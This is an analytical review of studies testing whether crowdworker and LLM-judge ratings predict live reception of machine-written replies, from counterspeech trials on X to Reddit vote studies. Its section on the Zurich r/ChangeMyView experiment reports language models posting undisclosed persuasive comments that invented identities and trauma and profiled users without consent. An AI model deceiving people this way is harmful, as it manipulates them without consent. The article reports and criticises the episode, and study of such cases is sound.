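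$$y_i = \alpha + \theta t_i + \beta^{T}x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome for user $i$, and $t_i$ is 1 if the user received the reply under test and 0 if they were in the comparison group. The list $x_i$ contains the user's characteristics, such as follower count and earlier hateful posts. The number of interest is $\theta$, the effect of the reply.

Only the generic warning had a significant benefit. People who received it published 1.03 fewer hateful posts than people who received no reply (p = 0.022). People who received a contextualised warning published 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received a generic one (p = 0.032). Contextualised empathy raised toxicity by 2.80 percentage points compared with generic empathy (p = 0.048). It also made people 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete their post, compared with no reply (p = 0.035).

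The evidence that contextualised replies did worse than no reply is weak. The extra 0.84 posts are relative to the generic warning, which had cut hateful posts by 1.03, so the contextualised warning did about as well as no reply. Only the deletion result shows a contextualised reply doing significantly worse than no reply, and the stock empathy message did almost as badly (2.62 points, p = 0.055), which suggests a problem with appeals to empathy in general. The deletion result also rests on few people. If the groups were equal in size, the fall from 7.13% to 3.74% amounts to about 18 users.

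### How much weight can the field results bear?

Bär and colleagues made 18 main comparisons, testing each of the four messages against no reply, and each contextualised message against its generic counterpart, on all three outcomes. If no message had any effect, about one of the 18 would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, but four did. If the tests were independent, four or more such results would occur by chance about 1% of the time. But the tests share users and a control group, so the true chance is probably higher.

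A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, would lower the threshold to 0.0028, and none of the four results comes close to meeting it. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the difference between the two warnings runs from about 0.1 to 1.6 hateful posts, so the difference could be negligible or larger than the generic warning's entire estimated benefit.

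Some of the results also depend on the analysis. Adjusting for users' characteristics cuts the gap in toxicity between the two empathy messages from 6.75 points to 2.80, so part of the raw gap probably reflects differences that existed before anyone replied. The difference between the two warnings was no longer significant (p = 0.107) when the researchers let the effects differ for paying subscribers to X. However, the new estimate describes only non-subscribers, so some loss of precision was to be expected.

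However, Bär and colleagues registered their plan in advance and got consistent results when they pooled the groups differently. The generic message had the better raw average in five of the six direct comparisons. The experiment gives fair reason to doubt that contextualised replies work better than generic ones, and weaker reason to think they do harm. No later version with more data seems to have appeared, and Cima and colleagues still cited the 2024 preprint in July 2026.

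### Did the raters get it wrong?

Cima and colleagues' generic baseline was a reply that a model wrote after receiving the toxic comment, which would have counted as contextualised in the X experiment. The crowdworkers therefore compared different kinds of machine-written reply, while the X experiment compared machine-written replies with stock messages. Both results could be correct, because giving the model the thread may improve its reply even if a stock warning works better than either version.

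| | Cima and colleagues | Bär and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Generic" reply | Written by a model from the comment alone | One of five stock messages |
| "Contextualised" reply | Written by a model with further context or Reddit training | Written by a model from the post alone |
| What the replies answered | Toxic comments in Reddit politics communities | Hateful posts on X |
| Model | LLaMA2-13B | Llama 3 70B |
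| Who reacted | Crowdworkers | The authors of the posts |
| What counted as success | Seeming adequate and persuasive | Deletion, fewer hateful posts, lower toxicity |

The posts also differed in severity. Cima and colleagues used a toxicity score to select comments, and one of their examples merely calls somebody "that idiot". Bär and colleagues looked for attacks on religious, ethnic and other groups. A gentle reminder about respect might work on the first kind of author but not on the second.

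Bär and colleagues came closer to a paired test by also running a survey. They showed human-written and machine-written warnings to 500 people recruited through the research site Prolific, who were equally likely to recognise either kind as a warning. On X, the human-written warnings reduced hateful posts and the machine-written ones apparently didn't. The survey showed that the model had followed its instructions, but it can't count as a failed prediction of the field result. Participants judged only whether the text read as a warning, which is much easier to achieve than changing someone's behaviour.

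### A live test that counted likes

A reply may also influence other people who read the hateful post, even if the person who wrote the post is unmoved. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues tested this on X in August and September 2023 (*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, 2024). Their openly labelled bot replied to 753 Polish tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees, while 729 similar tweets received no reply from it. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the replies using 23 articles that the researchers had checked.

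The researchers divided each hateful tweet's new likes by its new views. Among tweets that started a thread and gained at least ten views, this ratio averaged 0.0346 without a reply and 0.0266 with one, a drop of 23%. They found no significant change in three other subsets, such as tweets with at least 100 new views, and in one of these the ratio rose by 8%.

Podolak and colleagues report a p-value of 0.027 for the 23% drop, but their test appears to have been one-sided, meaning it could detect only a decrease. A two-sided test would give about 0.054. They also report a smaller p-value from resampling, but that method understated the uncertainty because it treated the reply group's average as exact.

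The two groups weren't fully comparable either. Human reviewers removed tweets that weren't really hateful from both groups. In the reply group, they also removed 168 cases where GPT-4's answer was poor, off-topic, false or otherwise unsuitable. Off-topic answers were common when a tweet contained a picture, video or link. Tweets with such content stayed in the control group and may attract likes at a different rate than other tweets.

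If the drop is real, it has more than one possible explanation. Readers may have found the tweet less appealing after seeing a reply to it. The ratio would also fall if the reply attracted new readers who wouldn't have liked the tweet anyway, although the median number of new views was slightly lower in the reply group (78 against 87.5). Other users' replies per view more than doubled in the same subset, from 0.0032 to 0.0081. These could have come from people defending refugees, or from the tweet's author and friends arguing back. Bär and colleagues treat the like ratio as a secondary outcome because it can't show whether the tweet's author reconsidered.

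About half of the bot's replies linked to a source. When they did, the rise in other users' replies was 24% higher, but the hateful tweet's like ratio was no lower. The comparison wasn't randomised, because the bot cited a source only when it had a suitable one. Even so, the result raises doubts about rating schemes that treat evidence as a sign of effectiveness. *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content* (2025), for example, scores replies on six qualities of the text and gives the top mark for evidence to replies with several pieces of supporting information.

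Before the trial, Podolak and colleagues asked 12 people whether replies from four earlier models were on topic, comprehensible and supportive of Ukraine. Then GPT-4 came out, and they switched to it because of its results on general benchmarks. The raters didn't judge the model used in the trial, so the study can't show whether ratings predict live reception.

### Onlookers and the person being corrected

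Crowdworkers who judge counterspeech are bystanders, since nobody has insulted them or is publicly telling them that they behaved badly. In *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, a review of 90 papers, Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) distinguish three audiences: the author of the hateful post, the people it attacks, and everybody else who sees it. They note that counterspeakers more often hope to reach the bystanders than the author.

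Counterspeech that helps one audience can fail with another. The review describes an experiment in which correcting false claims made participants more accepting of violence. In another experiment, factual corrections supported the targets of hate and discouraged them from hating back. A rater who calls a well-argued correction effective might be right about its effect on the targets but wrong about its effect on the person it answers.

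*Echoes of Discord* (2025) is one of the few studies of how hateful users react to counterspeech. It uses real Reddit conversations to examine their reactions, including whether they return with another hateful comment or a civil one. It also cites evidence that they may experience counterspeech as coercive and become more attached to their beliefs. This would explain why a reply that looks polite and reasonable to a crowdworker could annoy the person it addresses.

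But coercion doesn't explain the X results very well. A warning is more coercive than an appeal to empathy, and the stock warning did best. It may have done best because a warning can work without persuading anyone. Bär and colleagues' example of the strategy tells the user that such posts "can damage your personal and professional reputation". A user could still believe everything in the original post and decide to be more careful. If that is what happened, asking raters whether a reply is persuasive would miss how the most successful message worked. The contextualised warning may have done worse because it gave users more to argue with, or because they suspected that a machine wrote it.

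Bär and colleagues give another reason to distrust surveys, which is that people who say they are willing to be civil often don't act accordingly. A user might read a warning, sincerely promise to calm down, and post another slur during the next argument. The crowdworkers in Cima and colleagues' study were predicting a stranger's behaviour, not stating their own intentions, so this problem doesn't directly apply to them. But it does mean that surveying the people who wrote the hateful posts would be only a partial solution, because they know better than crowdworkers how a reply feels but may still be poor judges of what they will do later.

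No published study appears to have asked both outside raters and the people who wrote the hateful posts to judge the same replies. Recent research is more careful about what ratings mean, though. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) treats persuasiveness as a perceived quality of the text, not as a direct measure of its effect. Cima and colleagues make the same distinction in their extended report and call for field studies of toxic users and bystanders. *Echoes of Norms* (2026) studies bystanders in an experiment on counterspeech bots, using 27 examples of hate speech from a Chinese collection and replies that follow eight combinations of strategies.

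Field experiments on empathetic counterspeech have produced mixed results. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) found that encouraging users to take the perspective of minority groups reduced hate speech on social media and its amplification. Chung and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter experiment in which empathetic replies consistently reduced hate speech, though only slightly. Bär and colleagues modelled their stock messages on that experiment, but their empathetic message didn't reduce hateful posts, and fewer of the people who received it deleted what they had written. They suggest that X has become more hostile since the earlier studies, so users may face fewer repercussions for posting hate. If so, the same message can work on a platform one year and fail a few years later, and a single set of ratings could not have predicted both results.

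## Can raters or LLM judges predict what a community will upvote?

The crowdworkers who rated counterspeech had to guess how one hostile stranger would behave. Guessing which of two posts a crowd will prefer should be easier, and it is certainly easier to check, because platforms already display the votes on millions of human-written posts. A researcher can hide the vote counts, ask someone to pick the more popular post, and compare the answer with the actual votes.

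In two studies that allow the comparison, people correctly predicted what a community would upvote about 60% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a large 2026 test, LLM judges did worse than a simple model trained on votes and picked the most popular answer less often than a random choice would have.

### How often people pick the more popular post

A famous account gets more retweets than an obscure one whatever it posts, and some topics spread better than others. Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, controlled for both by comparing pairs of tweets in which the same account linked to the same page but worded the tweet differently. ABC, for example, twice posted a story about shops opening on Thanksgiving. The version about workers and families taking a stand drew 46 retweets, and the one that named two of the employers drew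 27.

The first tweet of a pair might still get more retweets just because it came first. To check, Tan and colleagues used 632,000 pairs in which the two tweets were identical except for spacing, so wording couldn't explain any difference in retweets. The counts nearly matched when the author had more than 5,000 followers and the second tweet followed within 12 hours, so the researchers kept only pairs that met both conditions. They then dropped the half with the most similar wording and kept the 10% with the most lopsided retweet counts, which left 11,404 pairs.

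On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 106 people judged 100 of these pairs, choosing the tweet they thought others would be more likely to retweet. Their average accuracy was 61.3%. One person scored 85% on twenty pairs and eight scored below 50%, but these differences don't show that some people are better at the task. If everyone's true accuracy were 61.3%, about ten of the 106 would still score below 50% on twenty guesses each.

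Each pair received 39 judgments, and the majority chose the tweet that did better in 73 of the 100 pairs. That is better than one person would do, but if each person were right 62% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. People evidently made the same mistakes. Luck may have decided some of the 27 pairs the majority got wrong, but hiring more raters would not have corrected the rest. When at least 80% of the judgments agreed, the majority was right more than 90% of the time, though fewer than a third of the pairs produced that much agreement.

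A classifier that Tan and colleagues trained on their pairs was right on 65.6% of new pairs, slightly better than the average person. They also cite an earlier experiment, with no control for author or topic, in which two people scored between 73.8% and 81.2%. Much of the apparent skill at predicting popularity may therefore come from recognising popular authors and topics, which doesn't help in choosing between two systems that reply to the same posts from the same account.

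The crowdworkers in the advice study by Zellers and colleagues did about as well, picking Reddit's top answer over the runner-up 59% of the time, with a margin of error of about 7 points. However, their task was to choose the more helpful answer, not to predict votes.

In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argued that a single annotator can't label how engaging a reply is, and that the task needs something more like a large collective vote. They trained a set of models called DialogRPT on 133 million pairs from Reddit. The models learned from feedback by comparing replies to the same comment that were posted within an hour of each other.

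Even so, Gao and colleagues went back to raters at the end to combine their separate models for upvotes, number of replies and length of the ensuing conversation into one score. Five people judged each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies, saying which they would rather send or receive, and the researchers used these answers to weight the models. This method treats the raters' preference as the correct answer, so it can't show whether raters predict votes.

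### Does it help to know the community?

Outsiders may guess badly because they don't know what a particular community likes. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) took unusual care to avoid this problem in *COMPO*. They had trained a language model to write answers for a named subreddit, one of Reddit's topic communities, and wanted to know whether members would prefer its answers to those of a model trained without subreddit names.

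The researchers looked for raters who resembled each subreddit's members, such as women for r/AskWomen and conservatives for r/Conservative. Of these raters, 58% were already at least occasional users of the subreddit they judged. The researchers asked newcomers to browse the subreddit for five to ten minutes and pay attention to the upvote counts. The raters then read a question with two generated answers and predicted which answer would get more upvotes in that subreddit.

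Raters chose the community-aware model 46.5% of the time and the competing model 37.1% of the time, and called the rest ties. The gap was widest in r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. Agreement between raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.36, much higher than for the manga jokes. The true level is probably lower, because when a batch had more than three raters, Kumar and colleagues kept the three who agreed most.

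This is about as close as an offline study has come to asking raters the right question, but nobody posted the answers on Reddit, so we don't know how often the raters were right. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge, and it agreed with the raters' majority 69.8% of the time. For the history subreddits, GPT-4 preferred the community-aware model in 62% of comparisons, while the human results were mixed. Without votes, we can't tell whether GPT-4 or the raters came closer to what those communities would have upvoted.

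Kumar and colleagues used real votes to test a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which of several outputs people will prefer. They gave it pairs of Reddit comments in which the more popular one was posted later, so extra time to collect votes couldn't explain its lead. Across five subject areas, the model picked the more popular comment 63.3% to 66.1% of the time without the subreddit's name and 64.2% to 66.2% with it. Adding the name improved accuracy by at most 1.2 points in any area.

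Knowing the community may still matter, because the reward model had two advantages that an outside rater lacks. It was trained on votes from the same subreddits, and the question often reveals which one it came from.

| Who or what chose | What they chose between | How often they picked the more popular one |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average (Tan and colleagues) | Two tweets with the same author and link | 61.3% |
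| Majority of 39 people (Tan and colleagues) | Two tweets with the same author and link | 73% |
| Trained classifier (Tan and colleagues) | Two tweets with the same author and link | 65.6% |
| Majority of three crowdworkers (Zellers and colleagues) | Reddit's two top-scoring answers | 59% |
| Reward model given the subreddit's name (Kumar and colleagues) | Two Reddit comments | 64.2% to 66.2% |

The rows are not a league table, since the pairs differ in how far apart their votes were.

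### How LLM judges compare with real votes

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They ranked each answer only against other answers to the same question, because a dull answer to a widely read question can get more votes than a brilliant answer to an obscure one. They then divided each ranking into four engagement levels, from 0 (lowest) to 3 (highest).

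These levels correct for the popularity of the question but not for timing. An answer posted within an hour of the question has had longer to collect votes than one posted a year later, and may have discouraged later readers from scrolling further. Gao and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both accounted for timing when they built their pairs.

For their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues chose 900 questions with one answer from each level. They also compared several ways of ranking real answers to the same question:

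| Method | Average rank correlation with votes | Picked the most popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 25.0% |
| ChatGPT as judge | −0.127 | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek as judge | −0.080 | 14.1% |
| Llama as judge | −0.004 | 8.2% |
| Claude as judge | 0.182 | 16.4% |
| Text embedding | 0.214 | 32.4% |
| Scores for logic, affect and expression | 0.359 | 43.5% |

Even a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a passage is about, predicted the votes better than any of the judges did.

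All four judges picked the most popular answer less often than chance, even Claude, whose rankings correlated positively with the votes. Tied scores are a likely reason. With four untied answers, a rank correlation can only be a multiple of 0.2, but the median for both Llama and Claude was 0.258, a value that arises when a judge gives three of the four answers the same score. If the researchers counted a tie for first place as a miss, the judges could fall below the 25% expected by chance without scoring popular answers lower than others. The weak correlations are therefore better evidence against LLM judges than the low success rates.

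The best method in the table also relied on a language model. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored each answer from 0 to 5 on ten qualities. Four concerned logic (such as the strength of the evidence), three affect (emotion and shared values), and three expression (such as whether the answer contained a quotable line). A small predictive model then learned from real votes how much weight to give each quality.

This gave the ten scores an advantage, because a judge that only reads the answers has no votes to learn from. Still, DeepSeek's own rankings had a correlation of −0.080 with the votes, compared with 0.359 when its scores were used. The scores apparently captured qualities that matter to users, but the model's own rankings gave those qualities the wrong weights. If so, showing a judge some of a community's past votes might help more than replacing it with a stronger model. Newer models may also do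 better than those in the study, where the models that wrote answers included the small Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024.

### What models think a popular answer looks like

Zhang and colleagues next asked four language models to write answers aimed at each of the four engagement levels. They trained a predictor to identify the intended level from the ten scores. On other generated answers, its ranking had a correlation of 0.947 with the intended one. On real answers, the correlation was −0.073, no better than chance. A predictor trained on real answers transferred much better, with a correlation of 0.759 on the generated ones.

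The models consistently treat the same qualities as making an answer popular, but users don't vote that way. The difference is greatest for logic. When DeepSeek answered subjective questions, it added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation to make an answer more popular, so the logic score correlated at 0.639 with the target popularity level. In real answers to the same kind of question, logic and votes correlated at −0.078.

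Expression correlated with real votes at 0.221, and affect at only 0.061. Zhang and colleagues conclude that users respond more to affect and expression than to explicit reasoning. Their evidence is much stronger for expression than for affect, and neither correlation is large.

The models also added more feeling and expression when asked for more popular answers, with correlations above 0.5 for both. They may simply have varied the quality of the answers to match the popularity requested. Real answers are often unpopular for reasons unrelated to quality, such as being posted late or coming from someone with no followers. That difference alone would make the popularity levels of generated answers easier to predict than those of real ones, regardless of how the models weigh logic.

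These findings are all correlational. Vivid writing may attract votes, or well-known authors may write more vividly and get votes because people know them. The figures therefore don't show that cutting an explanation or adding a joke would raise a reply's vote score. Zhang and colleagues built a method that finds and rewrites over-explained passages, and it reduced the gap between generated and real answers by an average of 54.4%. However, that gap is the distance between their scores for logic, affect and expression, not a difference in votes.

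### Generated answers that raters preferred

Zhang and colleagues also tested generated answers on 100 university students, all regular users of discussion sites. The students saw a question with a generated answer and a real one side by side, in random order, with the votes and the author's name hidden. They said which answer looked more like a real user's and which they would prefer to like or endorse.

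When the models wrote answers directly, without examples or later editing, the majority preferred the generated answer to the real one in 60.4% of 134 pairs (95% interval 52.0% to 68.3%), so the lead could be large or almost nothing. In 93.3% of the same pairs, the majority thought the real answer looked more human. Answers that the researchers had edited to explain less won 67.4% of their pairs, but the intervals for the two preference rates overlap.

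Nobody posted the generated answers, so the students' preference can't be compared with live users' reactions, and the 60.4% is not evidence that generated answers would beat human ones on Reddit or Zhihu. The design also did not require the real answer to be popular, so some generated answers may have beaten answers that users had also ignored.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The direct answers contained a lot of reasoning but little expression, which should have made them unpopular according to the vote data. Either the students wanted something different from ordinary users, or the qualities that distinguish popular human answers don't have the same effect in generated ones. A live trial could distinguish between these explanations.

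*On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models* (Heumüller and Ortmeier, 2025) found a similar preference among people who had shown they could recognise what a community valued. The study used 280 requests from Code Review Stack Exchange, where programmers post code and others suggest improvements. Four human judges with programming experience ranked the three top-voted comments on each request and one by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model.

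The judges' rankings of the human comments broadly matched the site's. They ranked the top-voted comment above the second and third, and comments the original poster had accepted above those the poster hadn't. They didn't reliably separate second from third place, where the median difference was only one vote. However, they ranked the generated comments above all the human ones, including those the poster had accepted.

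Researchers commonly validate raters by checking that they agree with votes on human replies, but this doesn't guarantee that they will judge generated replies reliably, since those may differ in ways that affect ratings. Heumüller and Ortmeier suspect that the judges rewarded GPT-3.5's polish despite instructions to ignore style, because its grammar and wording were noticeably smoother than those of most human reviewers. They propose running the human comments through an AI editor before repeating the test.

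The generated comments may also have been better. Programmers on the site might have voted for them as the judges did, but Heumüller and Ortmeier didn't post them. Even on the site itself, the comment that the poster accepted was the top-voted one only half the time.

### Using a model as the audience

Some researchers now replace the live audience with software. *HotComment* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes popularity as the joint result of the comment, the post it answers, the platform and the people who happen to see it. To try to capture this, the benchmark scores generated comments with a predictor trained on likes from Chinese news and video sites, and with a simulator in which a language model estimates how different groups of users would react.

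The predictor distinguished popular from unpopular comments with 82.61% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for the classifier that Tan and colleagues trained on pairs of tweets. But its task was easier, because a popular comment had to be among the fifteen most-liked under its post and pass a further threshold, while an unpopular one had ten likes or fewer. A developer choosing between two decent reply systems must make much finer distinctions.

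The simulator's rankings of comments scored 70.13 out of 100 in nDCG. This doesn't mean that the simulator was right 70% of the time, and the score means little without the score for a random order. For example, shuffling four comments with grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0 gives an average nDCG of about 81. The random-order score for *HotComment* depends on how many comments were in each list and how Wu and colleagues graded them, so it could be much lower.

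The two methods also rank models differently by the popularity of their comments. Of seven language models that wrote comments on text posts without special help, the predictor ranked Llama 3.1 8B last, while the simulator ranked it fourth and Baichuan2-7B last. At most one of these rankings can match live reception, but Wu and colleagues didn't release the comments to users, so we can't tell which one does, if either.

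Judges that agree with one another may still be poor at ranking systems. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had five small open models answer questions from r/AskReddit and gave the answers to three LLM judges from different developers. As a control, the judges also saw each answer paired with the wrong question. On a 1-to-5 relevance scale, they gave the correctly matched answers between 4.07 and 4.59 and the mismatched ones about 1.2.

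Krippendorff's alpha was 0.898 for relevance, far above the levels that human raters reached in the GIF and counterspeech studies. However, half of the answers belonged to other questions, and it is easy to agree that those are irrelevant. The judges scored the five models similarly, perhaps because the models were about equally good or because the judges missed real differences. Krishnappa and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings or upvotes, so the high agreement shows that the judges can recognise an answer to the question, but not that they can predict what Reddit will like.

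### Why the predictions go wrong

Some raters fail to predict votes because they are answering a different question, as may have happened in the GIF trial. Asking raters for a prediction solves only part of the problem. Tan and colleagues did this, and their raters were still wrong nearly 40% of the time.

Raters' unfamiliarity with a community is a separate problem, and there is little evidence on it. Kumar and colleagues had raters who knew the subreddits and a large collection of real comments with votes, but they showed the raters only generated answers. A test could ask the same people to pick the comment with more votes from each pair of real comments, with some pairs from a subreddit they use and some from one they have never visited. This would show how much familiarity helps and how accurately people predict votes, which the study did not measure.

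How the answers are displayed may also matter. A rater who sees two answers side by side has a reason to read both to the end and will notice if one leaves out a point that the other covers. Someone scrolling through a thread may read one line and move on. Thorough, well-organised machine answers would therefore have an advantage in a study but little on a live site, which fits the preferences that both Zhang and colleagues and Heumüller and Ortmeier found.

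None of these studies varied how replies were displayed, so this remains a guess. Live users also don't always react badly to thoroughness. Tan and colleagues found that longer and more informative tweets got more retweets, although tweets were then limited to 140 characters. A direct test would show one group of raters the replies in pairs and another group a single reply inside its thread, then compare both groups' judgments with the votes.

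Finally, votes are partly unpredictable because they depend on early luck and visibility as well as quality. Tan and colleagues chose their setting to minimise these effects, yet identical tweets still got different numbers of retweets (the correlation was 0.853). No rater could be right every time, so a score of 61% should not be judged against 100%. But luck doesn't explain all the errors. The majority vote of 39 people was right on 73% of the same pairs, so the typical person was missing something that others could see.

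## Does reception change when readers know or suspect a machine wrote it?

Researchers usually don't tell raters who wrote a reply, so the ratings won't show whether people dislike hearing from machines. Live users can react to the author of a reply as well as its content. The evidence that people dislike machine-written replies is weaker than one might expect, though such a dislike would explain why a well-rated system disappoints after release. In one field experiment on Reddit, where readers didn't know the source of the arguments, machine-written ones changed people's minds several times as often as human ones.

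A reader could dislike a machine-written reply because it sounds generic, as they would if a person had written it. They could also discount it because they know or suspect that a machine wrote it, or be angry that somebody hid this from them. A rater who isn't told who wrote the reply can react only to the style. These causes need different remedies, since better writing would help with a generic style but do nothing for people who feel deceived.

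### The University of Zurich experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes the original poster reconsider, they award its author a "delta". A delta is harder to earn than an upvote because it comes from the person the reply was meant to persuade. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes posters who abandon their view from those who only qualify it or concede a good point, and a delta can mark any of these.

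From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted machine-written replies there without telling anyone. According to their unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, they randomly assigned posts to three groups. In the generic group, language models saw only the post. In the personalised group, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned group, the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

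The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and an LLM judge chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content.

| Arm | Replies that won a delta (95% interval) | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% (13% to 25%) | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% (12% to 23%) | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% (5% to 14%) | 88.9 | 75.4 |
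| Human replies | 2.7% (2% to 3%) | | |

The percentiles compare each arm with individual users over the previous year. Regular users had posted at least 30 comments in that year, and experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The generic arm therefore did better than 96.5% of the experts.

Bystanders seem to have liked the replies too. The accounts gathered more than 10,000 karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 1,783 comments, which would average about six points each. The researchers give no comparable figure for comments written by humans.

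The personalised and generic arms won deltas at nearly the same rate, while the community-aligned arm won them about half as often. If the arms were of similar size, a gap as large as the one between the generic and community-aligned arms would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers had designed the community-aligned arm to match the subreddit's style and unwritten norms, so it should have done best if readers disliked generic machine prose.

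The researchers assigned posts at random, so this is causal evidence, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of style. The community-aligned arm used only GPT-4o, while the others drew on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, so the models may explain the difference. The fine-tuning may have changed the arguments as well as the wording. Every arm used an LLM judge, so the experiment can't show whether the judge helped.

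### Were the machine's arguments really better than people's?

The comparison with humans is less reliable than the comparison between arms because it wasn't randomised. People chose which posts to answer, while the system skipped any post that required knowledge of events after 2023. A human reply might also be a single hasty sentence, whereas each machine reply was selected from 16 drafts. The researchers still found similar results across topics and after adjusting for how quickly each reply appeared.

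The researchers also discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts they had answered, because those posts were later deleted. If stubborn posters delete their posts more often, the remaining posts make the replies look more persuasive than they were. Counting every deleted post as a failure would cut the average success rate from about 15% to about 7%. That is still well above the human rate of 2.7%, which might also fall if calculated the same way. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* criticises the lack of controls for deleted posts, trolls, other bots and the workings of the delta system.

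A bigger problem is that many of the comments made false claims about their writer. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments after the moderators released them. Of these, 42.9% claimed an identity, such as a profession or nationality, and 64.7% appealed to personal experience. One was written as if by a male survivor of statutory rape. A language model labelled the comments, but Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of its decisions about identity and found no systematic errors.

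The replies may have won deltas because they argued well or because readers believed biographies invented to suit the argument, which an honest human couldn't use. The released comments aren't labelled by experimental arm, so outsiders can't check whether the community-aligned replies did worse because they told fewer such stories.

The Zurich researchers report that no user suggested their accounts were using AI. Some users may have suspected it without saying so. The subreddit's Rule 3 apparently discourages such accusations, since the moderators later reassured users that it didn't stop them from discussing these accounts.

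### The reaction to disclosure

The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025, after collecting the data, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. The CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, listed some of the false identities, which also included a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators said their rules ban undisclosed AI and that they would have refused permission if asked. They called the subreddit "a decidedly human space", filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to prevent publication.

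The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that disclosure would have made the study infeasible. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It also told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

Besides the hidden authorship, the moderators objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics committee again. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The instructions for the model that profiled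 users falsely stated that those users had given informed consent. Swissinfo reported that Zurich's data protection commissioner was also concerned about the profiling.

Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported that the researchers had decided by 29 April not to publish. They later apologised to users for the distress and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, permanently stopped using the data. The draft is still available because Retraction Watch saved a copy before public access ended, but outsiders can't repeat its analysis without the data.

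The episode leaves little doubt that concealment can anger a community, but it doesn't show how users would have received the same replies with an honest label. The moderators locked the comments when they revealed the experiment, so there were no later reactions to compare with the original ones. People were also angry about the profiling, the invented trauma and the lack of consent, and that anger can't be separated from anger at machine authorship.

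In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, one moderator said the subreddit was happy to help researchers who asked first. These researchers had not asked, and they had manipulated users instead of just observing them. This fits the survey by Straub and colleagues, in which people who accepted some field experiments still cared a great deal about whether participants knew about them.

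Concealment may also make readers less receptive to replies written by people. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether users would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. If they don't, human commenters should have found it harder to win deltas after 26 April. Comparing delta counts from before and after that date would be a simple first check, though other things may have changed too.

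### Do communities downvote machine-written comments?

Many Reddit users choose to post machine-written comments, usually without saying so. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) cites research in which Reddit communities reacted to such content with scepticism and concern, and moderators introduced rules about it soon after ChatGPT's release. The paper's own study looked at whether machine-written comments get fewer votes.

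The researchers collected 38 million comments posted in 51 large subreddits between January 2022 and December 2024. They kept only the nine million comments with at least 250 tokens, because detectors work poorly on short texts. Their detector, Fast-DetectGPT, estimates whether a text is machine-written by comparing the probability a language model assigns to it with the probabilities the model assigns to altered versions. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector put the probability at 99% or higher.

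They then compared upvote scores within the same subreddit and month, wherever there were at least 50 comments of each kind. 76 of the 102 comparisons showed no consistent difference. In 25 of the other 26, the comments flagged as machine-written scored higher, with r/worldnews in June 2023 the only exception.

If machine authorship made no difference, about five of the 102 comparisons would be significant by chance, and they would be split between the two directions. Chance therefore doesn't explain the pattern, but other differences between the comments might. The flagged comments were longer, averaging 339 words in support communities, compared with 265 for the other comments. La Cava and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't match comments by topic or by the author's popularity. A well-known user who posts long answers could get more votes whether or not they used a language model.

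The detector's results are also doubtful in r/teenagers, which supplied seven of the significant months. The first of them was April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The early flagged comments were repetitive and badly punctuated, and La Cava and colleagues attribute them to older text generators. But people also post repetitive text, such as copied jokes, and a detector that relies on predictability might flag it.

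Another ten significant months came from r/relationship_advice, where the average Cliff's delta was 0.28 in favour of the flagged comments. The true difference is probably smaller, because the researchers calculated effect sizes only from random samples with a significant difference. In support communities, flagged comments also expressed more warmth and appreciation. People who ask for advice may welcome that, even if it sounds like a chatbot.

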